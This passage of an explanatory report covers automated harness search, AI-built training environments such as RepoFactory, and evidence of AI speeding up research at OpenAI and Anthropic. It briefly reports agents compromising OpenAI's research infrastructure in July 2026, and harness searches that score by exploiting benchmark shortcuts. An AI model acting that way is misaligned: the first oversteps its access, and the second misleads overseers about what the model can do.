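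On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search produced a harness that scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from, scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. More importantly, Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same tasks, so the harness may be partly fitted to them. They say the benchmark is too small to split into search and test sets, and they checked the code for signs of copied answers.

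In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did split a corrected version of the benchmark, with 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. They used a similar method, called AHE. Averaged over three models, the score on the final tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search.

They also compared the method with a simpler one that used the same amount of compute, in which the model made five attempts with the original harness and chose the best. On the full benchmark, without access to the tests, a single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of the tasks. Five rounds of harness changes lowered this to 67.4%, while choosing among five attempts raised it to 72.3%. A harness search has to be run only once, whereas extra attempts are needed on every new task, but this is an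 advantage only if the new harness helps on new tasks, which it didn't here.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out where such gains come from by comparing the new harness with the old one given the same amount of computing, and with a version of the new one without shortcuts that exploit the benchmark. Suppose a search raises a score from 40% to 60%. If extra computing alone would raise the old harness to 45%, it accounts for 5 of the 20 points. If removing the shortcuts lowers the new harness to 50%, they account for another 10. At most 5 points can come from a better design.

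Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 showed a significant gain. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra computing explained 14%. In a simulated household game, a search run for a very small model produced 503 lines of fixed rules that solved every task without calling the model. On a multiple-choice math test, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search offered the same unusual option, which was correct every time. All three search methods found this pattern. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pattern occurs in those too.

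Shortcuts mattered less on SWE-bench Verified. They explained none of the gain in four of the five combinations that improved, and 23% in the fifth. But in two of the five, the new harness did worse than the old one on new tasks. The search produced no gain on this benchmark for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study.

### What carries over to other models and tasks

Despite these failures, harness improvements can sometimes transfer. The table shows tests with a model or benchmark that the search hadn't used. The last row comes from *HarnessCompass* (2026) and the others from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

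| Search used | Test used | Starting harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
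| GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.8% |

Zhang and colleagues present all their results as evidence of general improvement, but the gains of about one point are too small to support that. The largest gain probably reflects a flaw in the starting harness as much as general improvement, because that harness made the model rewrite a whole file to change one line. Removing that requirement would help almost any model.

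Meta-Harness also found a way to look up solved examples to help models with new math problems. Across five models, it raised the average score by 4.7 points compared with using no examples, but by only 1.3 points compared with an ordinary keyword search. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness developed on three tasks about optimizing computer systems helped with similar tasks, even when used with a different model, but gave no clear benefit on unrelated ones.

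Developers need to improve harnesses that are already good, which is harder than improving simple ones. *TransHarness* (2026) cites a comparison in which an automatically improved simple harness still did worse than OpenCode, a mature hand-built one, with the same model. The paper also found that changes that improved results on the original tasks could worsen them on another benchmark. One remedy is to search for improvements on more varied tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of tasks from five benchmarks, so that a change has to work for several kinds of job. *TransHarness* searches on a separate collection of tasks and reports gains on other benchmarks, including for strong models in mature harnesses.

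Agents may also benefit more from adapting their harness to a specific job. Wang and colleagues tested this on 25 unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed harness, 59.3% when it could keep notes, and 77.5% when it could also write skills and tools. One tool compared successive images of the game. Unlike Terminal-Bench, these games give constant feedback and leave plenty of room for improvement. Each harness only has to work for one game, so the experiment doesn't test whether improvements accumulate from job to job.

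Some accumulated improvements also lose their value when a new model arrives. The Claude Code team removed its special search tools because current models can use ordinary terminal commands. But a check that enforces one project's rules should remain useful whichever model works on the project. The most durable gains may therefore be project-specific ones like those OpenAI's product team collected, although these are also the least likely to help on other projects.

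### Claude Code's own team

Anthropic builds Claude Code largely with Claude. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison in a July 2026 interview that an internal version of Claude Tag was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. An employee can tell Claude Tag to watch a Slack channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each one and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. Colleagues can then discuss the change and redirect the agent in the same conversation.

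The 65% figure counts a one-line fix the same as a major feature, so it doesn't measure Claude Tag's share of the work. It also excludes the pull requests Claude produces in interactive Claude Code sessions, which the team still prefers for its most complex tasks. Claude also writes a detailed prompt for each subagent when it divides a job among them, and Wu thinks it wrote the prompt for the tool that coordinates them.

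Claude also reviews every pull request. The most critical parts of the product, including the system prompt, have a human owner who must approve each change as well. For less central parts, Claude's review can be the only one. The team began with human review of everything and, over more than six months, removed it only for files where Claude's reviews were catching all the problems. When a bad change causes an incident, the team improves the automatic reviewer and adds the change to the tests for future versions of it. This resembles Lopopolo's method of turning each failure into a check.

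People still decide what Claude Code should become. Anthropic gives new features to its employees first and releases only those that enough of them keep using. Some faults are hard to measure. The team has tests for whether Claude fixes bugs correctly, but users have complained about other behaviors, such as Claude telling them to go to sleep or stopping after two of five steps to ask whether it should continue. The team is writing tests for these behaviors one at a time, and Wu says the team still isn't fully confident that a change to the system prompt improves the product.

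## 2025 to 2026: agents that help build the next models

Agents can also work on the model itself, which is the third level of the agent-building loop. This level matters more than the other two because a better model can do better work in almost any harness and may also be better at building its successor.

### Turning a repository into a training environment

Training a coding model takes thousands of environments. To make one for bug fixing, someone has to do four things:

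1. *Install the project.* Find the right version of every library it uses, and get its tests to run in a sealed container that behaves the same way each time.
2. *Get a fault.* Find one in the project's history by going back to the code before a fix, or plant one in code that works.
3. *Get the tests.* At least one test must fail because of the fault and pass without it. If no existing test does so, write one.
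4. *Check that the task can be solved.* The correct code must get full marks, and the faulty code must not.

Suppose an agent takes a calendar library with 400 tests and deletes the rule that years such as 2100 are not leap years. Three tests fail, and all 400 pass again when software restores the rule. A model then writes a bug report like one a user might send, saying that dates after February 2100 fall on the wrong day of the week. These steps produce a task with a known solution that the tests can score automatically. If no test had failed, the task would be useless, because a model could pass it by doing nothing.

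SWE-bench draws its tasks from real faults and kept only about one in 39 of the pull requests it collected. SWE-smith, released in 2025 by several of the same researchers, plants faults instead, so one installed project can supply many tasks. But most bug fixes are short jobs, and a model that practices only on them gets little experience of building a large program. Newer systems therefore remove the whole program and have the model rebuild it.

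### The Environment Evolution Loop

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) describes RepoFactory, a system that automates nearly all of this. Its construction agents run on Qwen3.8-Max, a large Chinese model. They start from Python projects that have their own tests, at least five source files and fewer than 40,000 lines, and skip projects that appear in established benchmarks. One agent installs each project and has to get every test to pass without internet access. Another writes a specification of what the program does and lists the functions and classes that the tests call. The model in training gets the specification and a workspace with the necessary libraries, and must rebuild the program. The original program stays hidden and is used as the reference for correct behavior.

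Earlier systems of this kind usually discarded a project if the finished task failed its checks. RepoFactory adds the Environment Evolution Loop, in which the construction agent can revise the original program, the specification and the tests together for up to 12 rounds. Its aim is to raise

*Q* = *A* × *C* × *S*.

*A* stands for validity. It is 1 if the original program gets full marks and the untouched workspace gets zero, and 0 otherwise.

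*C* measures how much the program's parts depend on each other. For a program with *N* functions, the software counts the ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls, including each function paired with itself. It then divides that count by *N*².

*S* measures the amount of work:

*S* = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + libraries used directly) − 2.

The table applies the formula to an invented program that uses three libraries.

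| Version | Functions | Functions an average one can reach | Lines | *C* | *S* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.050 | 2.20 | 0.110 |
| Parts connected more closely | 100 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.080 | 2.20 | 0.176 |
| Separate second part added | 200 | 5 | 8,000 | 0.025 | 2.51 | 0.063 |

The third version has twice as much code but a lower *Q*, because its two halves are unrelated. But the loop doesn't strictly follow the formula. In each round the agent tries to raise either *S* or *C*, and the loop keeps a valid revision if that number goes up. It would keep the third version if the agent had been trying to raise *S*.

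Software can calculate both numbers just by analyzing the code, so the agent gets feedback without waiting for another model to attempt the task. Both measures are crude, but *S* has some connection with difficulty. Qwen3.8-Max fully solved the task in 23.0% of its attempts in the fifth of environments with the lowest *S*, and in 13.4% in the fifth with the highest.

The loop's clearest benefit is turning failed projects into valid environments. From a sample of 500 projects, the agents produced 169 valid environments without repairs and 347 when allowed up to three repairs. RepoFactory made 10,159 environments in total.

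To turn these into training data, Qwen3.8-Max attempted each one five times. The researchers kept 10,947 good attempts and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to imitate them.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without the loop | Trained with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 70.9% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 42.4% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
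| SWE-bench Multilingual | 59.7% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 33.7% | 39.3% | 40.5% |

The largest gain by far, 22.6 points, is on NL2Repo-Bench, whose tasks are the same kind as those in the environments. The loop accounts for 5.1 of those points, and for 0.2 to 2.5 points on the other benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having thousands of whole-program tasks rather than from the loop.

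The researchers also trained the small model on about 11,000 of Qwen3.8-Max's attempts at SWE-smith tasks. It then scored 22.6% on NL2Repo-Bench, slightly worse than with no extra training, and 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which was clearly worse. A model already this good at fixing planted bugs may gain little from imitating solutions to them.

Even the best version of the small model scores well below Qwen3.8-Max's 55.9% on NL2Repo-Bench. The experiment shows that a strong model can build environments, solve them and pass on some of its skill to a weaker one, but not that a model can build environments that make its successor better than itself. Reinforcement learning could in principle produce such a successor, since the tests supply the score and no teacher is needed, but the researchers used only imitation.

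### A model that helped to create itself

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and called it the company's first model that had been instrumental in creating itself. OpenAI's staff had used early versions to debug the training run, manage the model's deployment and interpret its test results. This is more ordinary engineering than designing a successor, since none of these jobs requires an agent to decide how the next model should work.

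They can still shorten a project, since a fault in a large training run wastes expensive computing time until somebody finds it. OpenAI's staff were enthusiastic about the help, but METR's first productivity trial had shown that enthusiasm is a poor measure of time saved, and better data came later in the year.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people had worked.

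The agents' workload kept growing. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

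High usage shows only that people find agents worth running, so OpenAI also estimated how often they succeed without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rates for particular kinds of work, reported by OpenAI and iXBT, differ widely.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
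|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An automated supply of training environments may still be workable despite the 29%. RepoFactory's agents also failed at first on about two-thirds of the 500 sample projects, but the system could still produce thousands of environments because it detected the failures automatically and either repaired or discarded them. A low success rate matters much less when checking is automatic than when a researcher has to read each result to judge it.

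OpenAI warns that the increase since March may partly reflect a change in what its researchers ask for. For example, if monitoring made up 10% of tasks in March and 50% in October, and building environments made up the rest, the rates in the table would give an overall success rate of 34% in March and 54% in October even if the agents hadn't improved. The increase could also understate the agents' improvement, because OpenAI found that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

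Counting only unaided successes also understates how much agents help, because an agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still save most of the day. In the September data, which an AI classifier scored, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Who had the ideas

For its November report, OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. They credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another had the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.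 Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited only people.

These are the memories of a few staff, and when an idea comes out of a conversation, it is hard to say who had it. The change between the two models is too small to be called a trend. Researchers also complained that agents lack research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and that they produce careless work that needs a close check before anyone runs it at scale. One researcher agreed that people are still better at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last long.

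The same researchers said how much they would give up to keep their agents for three months. In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers measure how useful staff feel the agents are.

Research organizations that rely on agents also face a new kind of delay. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training containers and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted the Astra model further because of signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other projects onto the idle chips and offset about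 85% of the drop. Restrictions on one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has published less detailed data than OpenAI, but it let METR examine its internal records from August 12 to October 29. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees and published its assessment on November 5.

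METR's main conclusion, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is METR's judgment based on all its evidence.

One part of that evidence is public. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index, its own version of one that Epoch AI maintains. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y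 ahora sus modelos* (2026).

METR then asked what caused the change. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of the number. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and the agents supply the rest. METR was told that the agents contribute mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

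Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster. METR's team also had some disagreements about the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

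The staff surveys that remain in the public version are less useful. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick Slack polls and because one person's speedup on a task is different from a speedup of the whole company.

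The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best specific objection to the doubling. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually produces a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, the index suggests a speedup of only about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was never METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic left in the public version. That is true, but readers can't see the main evidence, and the public argument supports a speedup smaller than a doubling.

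Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors, in which case its models could improve faster than before without the whole field doing so. OpenAI's data fits this explanation. iXBT reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although its researchers also use agents all day. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and different sets of models, but it is a reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to other companies.

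Anthropic seems to accept something close to METR's number. It had set a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it got there. In August it reported that it had not yet reached that threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing for its stock-market listing, the company says it has crossed it, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

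### What an agent's research costs

METR uses the *expenditure horizon* to measure whether agents can improve AI systems more cheaply than people, as The Decoder explains in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the human on a larger one. The measure counts the cost of the agent's tokens, computing power for experiments and human time in the same currency.

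METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and estimated that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time is spent on ideas that fail.

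Six models then tried to improve on the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the upper end, an agent and a person would each get about a 1.3% improvement by spending $3,300, and the person would do better with any larger budget. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

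The low figures are largely inconclusive. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the best models it tested are now several generations old. Improvements are also unusually hard to find in the contest, because skilled volunteers had already found most of the easy ones. But most of the easy improvements have also been found in the models that leading companies want agents to improve.

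Other parts of research don't have a measured time to beat. In METR's November update, models also designed evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were good at coding by then, so the hard part was presumably deciding what was worth measuring.

### Does the speedup compound?

A company can work twice as fast without being in a feedback loop. If each new generation of models used to take a year, a one-time doubling of speed means every later generation takes six months. If each generation instead doubles the speed again, successive generations take six months, then three, then six weeks. METR's assessment supports a doubling so far, and the dispute is about which pattern comes next.

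Work that agents can't speed up limits the effect. Suppose that 60% of the work on a new model runs ten times faster and the other 40% takes as long as before. A project of 100 days then takes

60 ÷ 10 + 40 = 46 days,

so the whole runs about 2.2 times faster. If the agents finished their 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 days, which is only 2.5 times faster. The slow part, meanwhile, has grown from 40% of the schedule to 87%. Compounding therefore requires agents to keep taking over kinds of work they couldn't do before, or at least to make that work less necessary. OpenAI expects this problem too. It predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up more of its researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

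The limit may be looser in practice than in the calculation. If every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, a company's code output could grow only as much as its number of finished projects, which is at most 2.5 times in this example. Yet Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as valuable and as concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. One reader of Kwa's note reported that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas but find good ones only about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code goes into trying out ideas that fail.

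METR's case for faster growth is that it looked for obstacles and found none likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It considered data, the supply of better algorithms, and computing power for training and experiments. It isn't confident in this result, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The assessment still changed the minds of some well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says this was seriously wrong.

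Naam summarizes another explanation, from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, that much of the acceleration appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out only one of these inputs, faster growth in training compute, so METR and the economists could both be right if other spending grew enough. An acceleration that depends on rising budgets ends when the budgets stop rising. But the effect of spending is hard to separate from the effect of AI, because a company's spending on its own agents counts as an input and is also how AI speeds up research. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

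Naam bases his own argument on the length of tasks that agents can do reliably inside AI companies. Google DeepMind released data like OpenAI's with its model Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for unclear requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index would put the length at about six hours for Google, 41 times Naam's figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. The gap between the forecasts and Naam's figures for OpenAI widened from June to October.

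An 80% horizon of about 16 minutes is consistent with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. METR's formula, fitted to OpenAI's October success rates for its two groups of longer tasks, gives that 80% horizon and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's own tests show a similarly wide gap between the two horizons.

The difference from the forecasts arises partly because METR times people who are new to the task. Naam cites an estimate that a company's expert might be up to ten times faster. That would explain most of a 33-fold difference but leave a factor of about three, probably because real requests are messy. The slow growth since June is harder to explain, though five months of data from one company is not much for judging a trend.

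Naam's figures are good evidence that agents are not about to run AI research by themselves. They are much weaker evidence on whether agents speed it up, because a researcher can check an agent every 15 minutes and still finish sooner. METR found that most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from this kind of assisted work. The two positions conflict mainly over the next step, which would require agents to do long stretches of research without a person correcting them.

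Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that software can check and on open-ended ones. If they are right, using agents to build new models will mostly produce models that are better at checkable tasks, since those are the easiest to turn into training environments. People would then still need to choose research directions, even if progress were very fast. They also argue that AI's effects on society depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do.

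The chasm would also bias METR's main evidence, Anthropic's index, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to grade. Research that is harder to grade may have sped up less. But an index can also understate progress. METR points out that the models' scores on math benchmarks have not accelerated much, in a year when AI solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.
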